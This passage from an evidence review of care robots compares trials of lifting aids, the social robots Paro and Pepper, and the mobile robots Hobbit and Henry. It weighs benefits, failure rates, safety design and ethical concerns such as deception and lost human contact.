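A two-armed household assistant would face the same mechanics if someone asked it to pick up a person. Better software can improve its grip and timing, but the robot would still have to support the person's weight. This might not apply to a future robot that braced itself against furniture or used a separate hoist.

### Less pain, but slower transfers

*The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain* (Jung, Jeong and Kwon, 2024) compared care with and without machines in simulated rooms in Korea. The transfer "robot" was an electric mobile lift. The 22 carers were 62 years old on average and nearly all women, making them closer to the real workforce than the young men in many laboratory studies.

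With the lift, back-muscle activity during a transfer fell from 44 to 12 percent of the carer's maximum. Average pain fell from 2.4 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale among the 18 carers who still reported any. But the average transfer took 14.7 minutes instead of 4.5. The feeding and toileting robots also slowed the work, though a bed that turns the patient did not.

The test took place in a single day, without randomisation, and because of the pandemic the carers moved human models. Unlike some people in care, the models wouldn't panic, grab the frame or have a sore hip. The carers got faster with each session, so a practised team would probably need less than the extra ten minutes. Seven of the 22 carers said the lift most needed to improve its safety in use, more than chose anything else.

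In the Tokyo homes that Wu and Shino describe, a single carer makes 15 to 20 transfers before breakfast, so even a much smaller delay of ten minutes per transfer would add at least two and a half hours. Carers in that position will understandably lift by hand. *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device introducing direct touch* (Kurata, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 540 full patient transfers in which staff did 53 percent without any device.

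MHLW's claim that lifting machines save nine minutes per toilet visit seems to contradict the Korean result, possibly because the two measure different things. If two carers spend five minutes each moving a resident by hand, the transfer uses ten minutes of staff time. One carer with a machine can take almost ten minutes and still save staff time, though the resident waits longer. There is no saving if one carer could have done the transfer by hand.

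Most of the delay may come from slings rather than motors. *Time Efficiency and Ergonomic Assessment of a Robotic Wheelchair Transfer System* (Satpute, Uribe and colleagues, University of Pittsburgh, 2024) compares a hand-cranked floor lift with a paired robotic bed and wheelchair. With the floor lift, the carer slides a sling under the person, attaches its straps, cranks the lift, pushes it, lowers the person, and rolls them from side to side to remove the sling. With the robotic pair, the wheelchair's backrest swings away, the seat turns towards the bed, and a conveyor belt on the mattress draws the person up the bed.

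The robotic transfer took 144 seconds on average, and the floor lift took 526. Carers spent about 8 seconds bent forward by more than 20 degrees during the robotic transfer, against 282 seconds with the lift. The eight participants were mostly young men who had never moved a patient, and a healthy researcher played the patient. The study did not test manual transfers, so it shows that a robot can be much quicker than a sling lift, which is slow, but not how a robot compares with moving someone by hand.

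None of these trials took place in Europe, where the results might differ. British nursing organisations have promoted "no lift" policies since the 1990s. In a home that follows such a policy, a robot would replace a hoist, so the Pittsburgh comparison would be the relevant one. The Korean comparison is more useful for homes that still lift by hand.

### Two homes that kept their worn aids

*Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* (Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues, 2021) studied two Japanese nursing homes that had used wearable aids every day for more than two years. Observers followed carers through their day shifts and noted what they were doing at the start of every minute. The observers spent two days in units with three Muscle Suits and three days in a unit with one HAL.

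Carers wore the Muscle Suit for 9 percent of the units' total working time and HAL for 11 percent, mainly in the morning for transfers and toilet visits. They wore the Muscle Suit for 44 percent of transfers and HAL for about 46 percent. (The article's text gives 34.6 percent for HAL, but the counts in its table support the higher figure.) They did the rest without an aid, largely because they shared the few devices on a schedule.

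So even in homes that used these aids routinely, carers did more than half of the transfers without wearing one. If an aid cut the spinal load by a quarter whenever someone wore it, the average load across all transfers would fall by only about 11 percent. All 18 carers in the Muscle Suit units said it reduced their physical burden at least somewhat, and two-thirds of those in the HAL unit said the same of HAL. These answers are encouraging, but the researchers did not count back injuries or residents' falls, and they had picked the homes because the aids were in regular use there.

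### What changed for residents

Resyone seems to have made life less confined for three bedridden residents with dementia. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* (Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues, 2022) followed them and their 30 carers for six weeks. Each resident had needed two or three carers for a transfer, but needed only one with Resyone. After two weeks, the researchers asked staff to take the residents to places they rarely saw. One man began going out to the garden. One woman's trips along a corridor with a view outside rose from 19 to 79 percent of her recorded visits. Carers also recorded more positive facial expressions.

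This can't all be credited to the machine. Two of the residents had already used Resyone for months without such outings, and began going on them only when someone proposed a new routine. The total number of trips did not clearly rise, and for two residents it fell in the last two weeks, partly because one of them was ill. The study had no control group, and the carers who judged the expressions knew what result the researchers hoped for. Still, a transfer that needs only one carer makes a trip to the garden much easier to arrange.

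Most of the other field trials are small and focus on staff. In the Japan Research Institute's review, 95 percent of the 21 staff in a 2017 Yokohama trial of Hug felt less burdened. In a 2020 trial in Nagoya, 18 of 33 staff felt less physical strain after three months and nine had less back pain. Only one trial in the review's list of transfer aids reported fewer injuries to residents during transfers, and it involved two residents. That result is encouraging, but two residents are far too few to show that Hug prevents injuries.

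A trial could show whether lifting robots make transfers safer by recording falls, bruises and skin tears per thousand transfers, with and without the machine. It would also need to include the transfers that staff still do by hand, because if carers use the machine only for their calmest residents, it will look safe even if it isn't.

Japanese policy makes such a trial more urgent. MHLW and METI require that one carer be able to use any transfer aid on the priority list from start to finish. Without a second carer to steady the resident or notice a trailing foot, some transfers could become more dangerous even as the machine reduces strain on the carer's back.

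### When the power fails

If a lift relies on its motor to hold someone up, cutting the power lets the person fall. A resident whose hips are half a metre above the floor would hit it in about 0.3 seconds, at 3 metres per second, before any carer could react.

If a lifting robot's motor stops while it is holding someone, the danger depends on the drive. Robear's joints were "backdrivable", meaning that a push from outside could move them, which made its touch gentler. But without power, such a joint will also give way under a person's weight unless a brake locks it. A drive that can't turn backwards will keep holding the resident up, perhaps with their whole chest pressed against a pad, and nobody can get them down.

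Lowering a resident is also harder to control than lifting them. As the resident descends, their weight can turn the motor backwards, which makes it generate electricity. Wu and Shino's prototype had no circuit to protect it from the resulting voltage, so in the mode that follows the carer's movements, they tested only raising the seat, not lowering it.

A safe lift therefore has to do three things in order when its power or control system fails. First, it has to hold the resident in place. The usual solution is a brake that electricity keeps open and a spring forces shut, so a power cut applies it automatically. An emergency stop should have the same effect. A worn brake can go unnoticed until someone's weight is on it, so the lift should raise the resident a centimetre or two above the bed and pause to check that the brake holds.

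A lift can safely hold a resident in place only for a short time, because the straps and pads keep pressing on the body. The carer then needs a way to lower the resident slowly without mains power, using one hand and keeping the other on the resident. The hand-cranked lift in the Pittsburgh study already works this way. The carer turns a knob, and the resident's weight brings them down gradually against hydraulic pressure. The wheels must also still roll, so that the carer can move the lift if there is only floor beneath the resident.

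A lifting robot's straps or chest support should open by hand, but only once a bed or chair is carrying the resident's weight. A release that works at any moment would be quicker in an emergency, but it could also drop someone by mistake.

Some newer designs hold still by default. Kurata and colleagues' prototype hangs a sling from two cables, one near the neck and one near the hips, to reduce the swaying that frightens people in ordinary sling lifts. The carer keeps both arms around the person, and sensors measure the cable tension, which the system uses to estimate what the carer wants to do. In the main version, the motors pause unless the tension drops enough to show that the carer is lifting.

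In tests with twelve people and a 43-kilogram dummy, the carer's intention as inferred by the device matched the instructions more than 70 percent of the time. A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of safety because some errors are more dangerous than others. Staying still when the carer wanted to lift would do little harm, but moving when the carer wanted to stop is more serious. Pausing the motor is also not the same as applying a brake, and the tests did not include a power cut.

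## What do Paro and Pepper do for residents, and what harm can they do?

Paro holds the attention of residents with dementia better than a soft toy does, but the largest trial found no clear sign that it calms them better. Pepper improved emotional wellbeing in one small trial, while other studies describe humanoid robots that mishear people and take up staff time. Neither robot carries anyone's weight, so the harm they can do is mostly emotional, and few trials were designed to measure it.

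### How Paro works

Paro is 57 centimetres long and weighs 2.55 kilograms, about as much as a small newborn. Sensors in its fur detect touch, and it also reacts to sound. When someone strokes it or speaks to it, it moves its flippers, tilts its head, blinks and makes seal noises. It can't crawl, so it stays on a lap or a table until someone moves it. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of socially assistive devices, describes a basic model of emotions that makes Paro appear happy, angry or sleepy. Paro can also learn to respond to a name.

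A nurse or therapist usually brings Paro out, introduces it and encourages residents to stroke it. This makes the robot's own effect hard to measure, because half an hour with an attentive nurse might cheer someone up without any robot.

### The same seal, switched off

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, dealt with this problem by leaving residents alone with the seal. Their trial covered 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, and they randomised whole homes rather than individuals. Residents in nine homes got Paro for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Residents in ten homes got the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, and the other nine homes carried on as usual. A research assistant handed over the seal with a fixed script, left, and came back to collect it.

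Both seals had the same fur and came with the same short visit, so comparing them isolates the effect of the movements, sounds and responses. The comparison with usual care is much less specific because it also includes the comfort of holding something soft and the effect of the visit.

Researchers coded videos of each resident and reported the results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread in residents' scores. In week ten, for example, the score for looking at the seal rose by 20.8 points with Paro and by 8.5 with the switched-off seal. Dividing the 12.3-point difference by the spread of about 18 points gives a d of 0.68. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium. The table shows the trial's main analysis, which gives a slightly lower figure for looking.

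| Outcome | Paro compared with the switched-off seal | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | Not applicable |
| Talking | 0.29 | Not applicable |
| Showing pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 |
| Less agitation on video | No clear difference | 0.12 |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The finding of "no clear difference" leaves open whether Paro was more calming than the switched-off seal. On video, Paro reduced agitation by an estimated 1.28 points more than the switched-off seal, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.66 to 4.21. That range includes both zero and 3.33 points, Paro's whole advantage over usual care, so the robotics could account for all of Paro's calming effect or none of it. The staff ratings don't help much, because many staff left the questionnaire blank or incomplete.

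Some of Paro's appeal was novelty. In the first week, Paro gave residents more pleasure than the switched-off seal did (d = 0.59), but by week five the difference was no longer significant. Residents kept looking at Paro more than at the switched-off seal throughout the ten weeks, but five weeks after the sessions ended, there was little sign of lasting benefit.

Paro costs about 6,000 US dollars, according to *Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2022). Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy can be a good substitute when money is short. That seems right if the aim is comfort. The case for Paro is stronger with residents who respond to very little, and this trial included many of them. Outside the sessions, most participants were sitting, wandering, lying down or asleep.

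### Sessions with a nurse, and sessions without one

Jøranson and colleagues tested Paro in ten Norwegian nursing-home units with 60 residents. Some units held half-hour group sessions with Paro, led by trained nurses, twice a week for 12 weeks, while the others continued as usual. When the sessions ended, the changes in agitation and depression did not differ significantly between the two groups. Three months later they differed significantly, by 5.5 points on the agitation scale and 3.9 on the depression scale. Residents who had spent time with Paro had improved, while the others had got worse.

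The benefit appeared only after the robot had gone, which is odd. The confidence interval for agitation, 0.06 to 10.97, almost included zero, and in such a small trial a few residents declining in the comparison units could have produced the result. Those units also had no extra group activity, so even a real benefit may have come from the nurse and the company of the group rather than the robot.

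In a newer Japanese trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) tested whether Paro works with hardly any staff help. In six group homes for people with dementia, staff put Paro on the day-room table, announced that it was there and mostly left residents alone with it. Sessions lasted an hour and took place once a week in some homes and three times a week in the others. After a month, staff in the homes with three weekly sessions found residents' symptoms less of a burden than staff in the other homes did, by 3.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). The symptoms themselves did not differ significantly between the two groups.

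This is weak evidence that Paro relieves carers. The trial had no group without Paro, and the care workers who scored the burden also knew how often the robot was brought out. The pandemic ended the trial early, with 85 residents instead of the planned 147. One author works at the institute that developed Paro.

It is also unclear which residents are likely to benefit. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a scoping review, describes a ten-week study in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more from Paro. That study recommended Paro only for people with low to moderate agitation. But in the Norwegian trial, Paro was associated with better quality of life only among residents with severe dementia. The nurse's involvement may account for the difference, since a person with severe dementia may need someone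 to start the interaction. Until a trial tests this, staff would do better to decide who uses Paro by how each resident reacts than by diagnosis.

### What the pooled trials add

The newest meta-analysis, *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026), finds too little evidence to recommend care robots as routine treatment. It covers 34 randomised studies of robots that interact socially, with 2,476 participants, including children. Four studies measured agitation, all with Paro. Their pooled effect was 0.32 in favour of the robot, on a scale much like Cohen's d, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.71.

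A year earlier, *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had reported that robots do reduce agitation. Its estimate was almost the same, 0.36, but with an interval from 0.17 to 0.56. On agitation, the two reviews share only the Australian and Norwegian data, and they calculate uncertainty differently. When the trials' results look consistent, Fan and colleagues assume that all the trials measure one common effect. Kim and Jeon allow the true effect to vary between trials, and they widen the interval when there are few trials. Their approach seems more realistic, because a nurse led the session for some residents while others were alone with the seal.

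Of the seven outcomes that Kim and Jeon pooled, only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, with an effect of 0.44. When the six studies were left out one at a time, the result became non-significant in five of the six analyses. It is also not independent of the agitation result, because all four agitation trials are in this pool too, mostly with the same questionnaires. The largest single effect came from Joy for All robot pets, which are cheaper than Paro and do less.

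Both reviews draw mainly on comparisons with usual care. Kim and Jeon's agitation analysis uses only the usual-care comparison from the Australian trial, which also tested a switched-off Paro. So even a more conclusive pooled result would not show that the robot works better than a toy. Kim and Jeon's review also has some errors, such as crediting a Norwegian result to a Spanish trial in one passage. Its cautious conclusion is still probably right, because the trials are small and residents and staff always know who has the robot.

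### Pepper in the CARESSES trial

Pepper weighs about 29 kilograms and has a tablet on its chest. It uses its arms for gestures and can't help anyone out of a chair. It can talk, play music and videos, and lead activities that developers have prepared.

In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) gave Pepper software meant to adapt to a person's culture. With a resident who identified as English, it might wave and bring up football or the Second World War. A simpler version guessed, so it might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. Both versions adjusted to the person's answers over time. Residents could also use the robot to play memory games or call their families.

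Thirty-three residents completed the trial, thirty in England and three in Japan. Two groups each used a different version of the robot for six sessions of up to three hours each over two weeks, and a third group had only their usual care. Emotional wellbeing improved more with the culturally adapted robot than with usual care. The effect was large (partial eta squared = 0.258), meaning that group membership accounted for about a quarter of the variation in final scores that starting scores didn't explain. Loneliness decreased slightly but not significantly.

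This comparison involved only about 22 people. When Kim and Jeon converted the result to their own scale, the confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 2.04, so the effect could be small or very large. The trial also had no group that received either equally long visits from a person or a tablet with the same music and videos. It lasted two weeks, too short to show the boredom that set in after a few weeks with Pepper in the home Wright studied.

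The participants were also unusually suitable. Staff nominated residents who could hold a conversation and were unlikely to be aggressive, and the researchers then screened them for memory and frailty. Of the 99 eligible residents, 45 agreed to take part, and ten of those dropped out before the tests began. The most common reason for declining was tiredness. The result therefore provides little evidence about residents with advanced dementia or people who don't want a robot in their room.

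### Mishearing, preparation and the end of production

Pepper often struggles with conversation. *Development Issues of Healthcare Robots*, a case study from December 2020, describes filmed conversations between Pepper and older people with dementia. The robot had trouble picking up their voices accurately and could not respond well to anything its developers had not anticipated. It had these problems even though a person could control its words and head movements remotely.

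Residents can also have trouble hearing the robot. In Trainum, Tunis and colleagues' *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* (2023), a review of 69 studies, four studies reported this problem and nine reported technical difficulties. A television playing in a common room makes it harder for residents and robots to hear each other. Mishearing can be more than an annoyance if a resident asks for help getting to the toilet and the robot plays a song instead.

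Zora, a smaller humanoid, has had similar trouble. It is a Nao robot, about 58 centimetres tall, with software for leading exercises, music and stories. Melkas and colleagues introduced it in Finnish care facilities for ten weeks. Yuan and colleagues recount that it pleased some residents but irritated or frightened others. Staff needed a lot of time to learn and operate it. But some staff who felt shy about demonstrating exercises in public were relieved to let the robot do it, a benefit that would not appear in a count of minutes saved.

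CARESSES also needed a lot of support. The team spent about an hour setting up equipment in each resident's bedroom, used the first session for training, and watched every session by audio and video from nearby. For safety, Pepper stayed in one spot and only turned to face the resident. Although Pepper talked by itself, the trial did not test whether people could leave it unattended.

SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020, after producing about 27,000. Aldebaran, the French company that developed Pepper and Nao, went into receivership in 2025. Care homes can keep using the robots they already own, but a talking robot, unlike a soft toy, depends on software updates and often on remote servers, so residents can lose functions they rely on if the supplier fails.

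### Robots that talk with a language model

Large language models let newer robots reply to almost anything, which addresses one of Pepper's main limitations. By 2025, some German care homes were using Navel, a small robot with an expressive face, and some Australian homes were using Abi, a colourful humanoid. Both use language models, so residents can talk with them in their own language about their own lives, without developers having to choose the topics. Neither robot does physical care.

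The evidence of benefit is dated. Kim and Jeon searched for trials published up to late April 2026, but the newest trial they included dates from 2024. The humanoids they name are older designs such as Pepper, Nao and Kabochan. Use in a care home shows that residents will talk to a robot, but a trial is needed to find out whether they feel less lonely after three months or would have preferred a visitor.

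Better conversational software may also make a robot's mishearing harder to notice. When a scripted robot mishears someone, its answer often makes no sense, so the person can tell that something went wrong. A robot using a language model can give a fluent, friendly answer to something the person never said. This is an inference from how the two kinds of software work, and it may not hold if developers make the robot check what it heard before replying, especially about pain, medicine or a request for help.

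A care home evaluating one of these robots should also ask whether a person is choosing its words, as people could do remotely with Pepper in the December 2020 study. A demonstration with a hidden operator is little evidence of how well the robot would cope alone at night.

### Harm without physical force

Paro made some residents angry. In the Australian trial, the Paro group showed more anger than the usual-care group in weeks one and five, and more than the switched-off group in week five. The differences were small (d between 0.20 and 0.26) and came from a few people. In the videos, residents were angry because Paro had interrupted what they were doing, because others kept handling it, or because someone took it away. Moyle and colleagues accept that this may be an adverse effect of the robot.

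Staff have to take Paro away from residents because the care home shares it. Yuan and colleagues warn that residents easily become attached to robot pets and that a home with few of them has to decide who goes without. They suggest giving each resident their own robot if the home can afford it. This would prevent quarrels and spare residents the upset of having the robot collected, but it could make it easier for them to withdraw from other people. Some staff feared this for Ito, the resident in Wright's account who took Paro to her room. The CARESSES researchers planned for the possibility that participants would miss Pepper and spent extra time with them after the trial. An ordinary care home or family might not think to do this when a subscription ends or a robot goes for repair.

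Attachment to a robot can be unwelcome. In two of the studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed, older people thought the robot depended on them and felt a responsibility they did not want. A resident who needs help with meals may worry about whether Paro is being looked after.

Paro's fur can also carry germs between residents who touch their faces, cough or eat while holding it. Paro can't go in a washing machine, so staff have to clean it by hand. The Japanese trial, in which four or five residents shared each Paro, reported no harm, but neither it nor the Australian trial included infections as an outcome. The risk is plausible and preventable, but its size is unknown. During an outbreak, a home may have to withdraw Paro or keep it with one resident when visitors are also staying away.

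A talking robot can harm residents by giving them wrong information. Suppose a resident asks whether they have taken their evening tablets. Even without access to the medication record, a robot that uses a language model may answer with a confident yes or no. If the answer is wrong, the resident could miss a dose or take it twice. Pepper's prepared scripts make this less likely because developers can leave the subject out. Language-model robots need an equivalent limit, such as passing every question about medicine to a carer.

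Some false answers are harder to judge. Suppose a woman with dementia asks when her husband, who died ten years ago, is coming home. Telling her the truth may make her grieve afresh each time, but saying "soon" would be a lie and may leave her waiting at the door. Experienced carers often ask her about him instead. A robot could learn to do this, but it would need to know that he is dead and notice whether the conversation is helping her.

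These cases show why "no adverse events" in a short trial is only weak evidence of safety. The Japanese trial excluded people who showed an aversion to Paro, and CARESSES excluded those likely to be aggressive towards the robot. These were sensible precautions, but they removed the people most likely to react badly. A home assistant that talks to whoever is in the room would encounter such people too.

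### Is a robot companion a deception?

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots can't give older people real care or companionship, because robots don't have feelings or care about anyone. In their view, a person who feels loved by a robot is mistaken, and being happy because of a mistake is not the same as having a good life. They also feared that robots would replace the carers and cleaners who are some residents' last regular human contact. In 2012, Amanda and Noel Sharkey raised similar worries about deception, infantilisation and lost human contact, but thought people should weigh these against the benefits.

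One reply is that a resident might enjoy Paro without being deceived, just as adults cry at films and talk to their cars without believing anything false. This works fairly well for Pepper, whose users often have no illusions about it. In interviews for the 2025 study *Does Humanness Matter?*, an older person remarked that Pepper has no human emotions and that "You can't implant them." The reply is weaker for someone with advanced dementia who may take the seal for a living animal. Yuan and colleagues cite Sherry Turkle's accounts of nursing-home residents who transferred feelings about family members to robotic dolls.

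The Australian trial found no clear difference between the moving seal and the switched-off one in calming people. If comfort depended on a convincing imitation of life, the moving seal should have worked better. A home that objects to deception could therefore try a motionless toy first and perhaps lose little. However, some residents may have believed that the motionless seal was alive too, and the researchers did not measure what residents believed. The confidence interval was also wide, so the trial cannot rule out a calming effect from the robotics.

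Another reply is that relieving residents' distress matters more than whether they know Paro isn't a real seal, particularly if the alternative is a sedating drug. The argument is strong in principle. Doctors often prescribe psychotropic drugs for agitation in dementia, despite their side effects and uncertain benefit. In an American trial, Petersen and colleagues reported that residents with Paro needed fewer of these drugs. But Kim and Jeon found that the trial's published table and summary are inconsistent about whether anxiety and depression rose or fell. The evidence is still too uncertain for the prospect of fewer drugs to justify misleading residents.

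The Sharkeys' worry about infantilisation is harder to answer with a mood score, because a resident can smile at a toy seal and still feel humiliated, or their daughter can find the scene humiliating. In two of the studies in Trainum and colleagues' review, older people showed no interest in robots they regarded as toys. *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, a 2026 interview study, reports views ranging from clear rejection to acceptance of Pepper as a second-best option. Letting residents refuse the robot addresses much of this objection, at least for those who can make their wishes known.

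The most serious concern about these robots is that residents will lose human contact, and the trials barely test it. They add a robot to normal care, while the Sparrows worried that homes would use robots to provide less care. Supporters say robots bring people together, and many of the studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed reported more contact between residents and other people, though someone often led those sessions. When Moyle and colleagues left residents alone with Paro or a switched-off version, the residents seldom used either to engage with other people, and used Paro for this no more than the switched-off toy.

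Moyle and colleagues recommend using Paro when staff are busy elsewhere, but not as a replacement for staff time. This rule is reasonable, but a short-staffed home could use it to justify using Paro at any time. A manager could check by recording how many minutes carers spend talking with each resident before the robot arrives and again six months later. If the minutes fall, Paro has replaced staff time, even if the home didn't intend it to.

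## How well have mobile robots worked unattended among older people?

Mobile robots have run for days or weeks among older people with no engineer beside them, but they often needed help from whoever was nearby. The most detailed evidence comes from two European projects. Hobbit, a one-armed robot, spent about three weeks in each of 18 private homes. Henry, which had no arm, patrolled a care hospital in Vienna. Both could usually find their way around, but Hobbit rarely managed to pick anything up.

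Trials of mobile robots working unattended among older people are rare. Trainum and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, only six of which were about robots that help carers with their tasks. Of the 57 studies that gave a duration, ten lasted less than a week.

### Hobbit in 18 private homes

The developers of the Hobbit robot wanted to help people over 75 keep living at home, mainly by preventing and detecting falls. The robot is 1.25 metres tall and drives on wheels. Its gripper can lift small objects off the floor onto a tray, and users control it by touchscreen, speech, gestures or call buttons around the home. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes the trials, which ran from April to August 2015 with seven users in Austria, seven in Sweden and four in Greece. All 18 lived alone and could use any function at any time, with no researcher present.

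Hobbit also acted without a command. After three hours without contact, it searched the rooms for the user and asked whether they were all right. If it couldn't find them or got no answer, it called out for up to 15 minutes and then phoned a relative or another emergency contact.

The researchers ruled out homes with stairs, high doorsteps, fixed carpets or free-roaming pets, and people whose dementia would stop them from understanding the robot. In the homes they accepted, they took up rugs, moved cables, mirrors and furniture, and laid ramps over thresholds. Users could phone for help at any hour, and engineers visited when advice by phone wasn't enough.

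The robots spent about 370 days in the homes. Set-up and training took 31 of those days, and the robots were off for another 75, which left 268 days of use. For each function, the team recorded the days on which it failed completely or worked only partly. Bajones's summary percentages count a partly working day as half a success. The table below lists complete failures and partly working days separately.

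| Function | Days without a fault | Days partly working | Days not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing music and other audio | 235 (88%) | 15 | 18 |
| Stopping on command | 208 (78%) | 39 | 21 |
| Driving to a chosen place | 183 (68%) | 61 | 24 |
| Emergency function | 155 (58%) | 82 | 31 |
| Following the user | 40 (15%) | 31 | 197 |
| Reminders | 18 (7%) | 147 | 103 |
| Picking up an object | 14 (5%) | 87 | 167 |

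The robot never got through a day without faults in finding and bringing objects that the user had taught it to recognise. *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* (Vincze, Bajones and colleagues, 2016) reports a better but still poor result for picking things up, which worked without difficulties on 18 percent of days.

The robots' logs also show that the pick-up function rarely ran to the end. Users started it 592 times, and one Austrian user made 272 of those attempts. In all, 543 attempts ended early because someone cancelled them or another command took over. Some of the other 49 may have failed too, since the logs didn't record whether the gripper was holding anything. Users still rated the function among the most valuable and would have wanted it if it had worked.

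The missing reminders may be the more worrying failure, because people can come to depend on them for medicines and nothing alerts them when one doesn't arrive. Bajones thinks that another setting had blocked many of the missing reminders and patrols without the user knowing. If so, the robot was working as its designers intended, but the user still didn't get the reminder.

Hobbit also raised 555 emergency alarms, about two for every day of use, and users raised another 94. No real emergency happened in any of the homes, so the trials could show how often the robot raised a false alarm but not how often it would miss a fall. Some of the alarms came from the fitness programme, when Hobbit mistook an exercise for the emergency gesture of crossed hands. An alarm took priority over everything else, so it could shut down a game partway through.

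None of the participants said Hobbit made them feel safer at home. One pointed out that someone lying on the floor might not be able to press its red emergency button. Most enjoyed trying the robot but were also rather glad to put their carpets and furniture back.

### Henry in a Vienna care hospital

Henry worked in a busier place, the Haus der Barmherzigkeit, but had simpler tasks. About 350 people, many with severe dementia, live there, and about 465 staff work there. Henry is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms. It was part of STRANDS, a European research project on robots that run for long periods without engineers intervening.

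*A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital* (Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues, 2017) describes Henry's first trial, which lasted 15 days in May and June 2014. During office hours, the robot drove round the ground-floor corridors, where staff push beds and wheelchairs, and checked that certain doors were shut and the fire extinguisher was in its place. Twice a day it stood in the lobby and offered passers-by information on its screen. The researchers watched these lobby sessions for half an hour at a time, 12 hours in all. They lost six more sessions to technical problems, about one in five of those planned.

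Henry ran for much longer without a breakdown the following year, when its tasks included showing residents the menu and the news. Its longest run rose from about seven days to fifteen, according to Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) in *The STRANDS Project*. Total running time divided by the number of runs rose from 28 hours in 2014 to 131 hours in 2015. The team credits sturdier software, which could, for example, restart a crashed component by itself. Henry and a sister robot in an English office made seven runs between them in 2015. Four ended because of faults outside the team's own software, such as computer or network problems, and another ended when a decorator switched the robot off.

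The length of a "run", however, overstates how much a robot works unaided. It includes time spent charging at night, and the run continues if a passer-by pushes the robot free. A run ends when the robot has a failure it can't recover from, or when an expert has to step in without the robot having asked. In 2014, Henry's total of almost 21 days included only 49 hours of active work.

The robots needed that kind of help often. When something pressed the bumper, a cut-off stopped the motors, and the robot had to ask someone to push it clear. In 2015, people freed the robots this way 177 times across the care hospital and the office, or nearly three times a day. The robots also recovered from 707 failures to find a path, sometimes by waiting or backing up and sometimes by asking for help. The published figures don't separate the two sites, so they don't give a rate for Henry alone.

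### How far the figures can be compared

The table puts the two robots side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Measure | Hobbit, 18 homes, 2015 | Henry, Vienna, 2014 | Henry, Vienna, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time running | 268 days of use | 20 days 19 hours, including nights | 27 days 8 hours, including nights |
| Longest run without expert rescue | – | 7 days 3 hours | 15 days 6 hours |
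| Share of permitted hours spent on tasks | – | 38.8% | 53.5% |
| Distance | – | 27.9 km | 23.4 km |
| Tasks completed | – | 1,985 | 865 |
| Fault-free days | 68% for driving to a place, 5% for picking up | – | – |
| Help from people | Phone line at all hours, visits by engineers | Passers-by and engineers | Passers-by and engineers; nearly three bumper releases a day per robot, averaged with the office |

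Only the two columns for Henry use the same definitions, and even their task counts are a poor measure of how much the robot worked. Checking a door takes a moment, while offering information can take tens of minutes, so a robot that completed fewer tasks may have worked for just as long.

Hobbit's results can also look very different depending on the measure. Vincze and colleagues report a "service rate" of over 98 percent for navigation, which users found sufficient, yet driving to a chosen place went wrong in some way on about a third of the days. These figures are compatible because Hobbit logged roughly 20 commands a day to come, go somewhere or recharge. If each of 20 trips has a 98 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, leaving a failure on about a third of days. A buyer should therefore ask for both the success rate per trip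 and the share of days with a failure.

Three other robots with arms, Care-O-bot, Lio and GARMI, lack the figures needed for this comparison. Care-O-bot has brought people water in care-facility trials, but Vincze and colleagues consider it too large for private homes because it would hardly fit through the doors. Lio, a Swiss mobile robot with a padded arm, has worked in care facilities in Switzerland and Germany. GARMI, from Munich, is a two-armed research robot. There seem to be no published field counts of faults and human help for Lio or GARMI that are as detailed as Hobbit's. Lio's use suggests that some facilities will accept a mobile robot with an arm, but we can't tell from it how often staff have to rescue the robot.

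### What each safety measure cost

The bumpers on both robots stopped the motors on contact, a simple method that doesn't depend on the robot recognising a person. However, Henry then couldn't move away by itself. Hobbit's main bumper was at floor level to keep feet from getting under the robot, so it could miss a shelf sticking out just above it. The developers recommend a second bumper at a height of 20 centimetres.

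Both teams mapped the building and decided where the robot could go. Henry couldn't plan a route through the no-go zones on its map. Hobbit stayed out of some rooms because they were too small or too private, so it couldn't check them for someone who had fallen. It called out partly as a substitute for going in. Users could send Hobbit only to preset places, even though chairs and people move around in a home, and they found this frustrating.

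To keep the price of Hobbit's parts down to 16,000 euros, the developers used depth cameras instead of laser scanners. While the robot was driving, its head camera pointed straight down, mainly to avoid hitting anyone's feet, so it couldn't look for the user. Hobbit also had no camera facing backwards, so the team let it reverse only out of its charging station, after a spoken warning. Users wished it could also reverse in narrow rooms. Henry could turn its head camera round and back up along the path it had just taken. This is a better solution but needs more equipment.

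The Hobbit team avoided the danger of stairs by turning down homes that had them. Vincze and colleagues recommend at least two and preferably three independent safeguards against driving over an edge, such as infrared floor detectors and blocked areas on the map. They also warn that depth cameras don't detect glass, so a home with glass doors may need ultrasonic sensors too.

Hobbit's arm did little more than pick things up from the floor and put them on the robot's tray, where the user could take them without putting a hand near the gripper. It couldn't reach things on shelves, which 80 percent of 105 older people surveyed before the trials had also wanted a robot to do. Cost, technical difficulty and safety all contributed to this limit. Even when the arm was folded, its shoulder stuck out slightly past the robot's body and could catch on furniture or a door frame as the robot turned.

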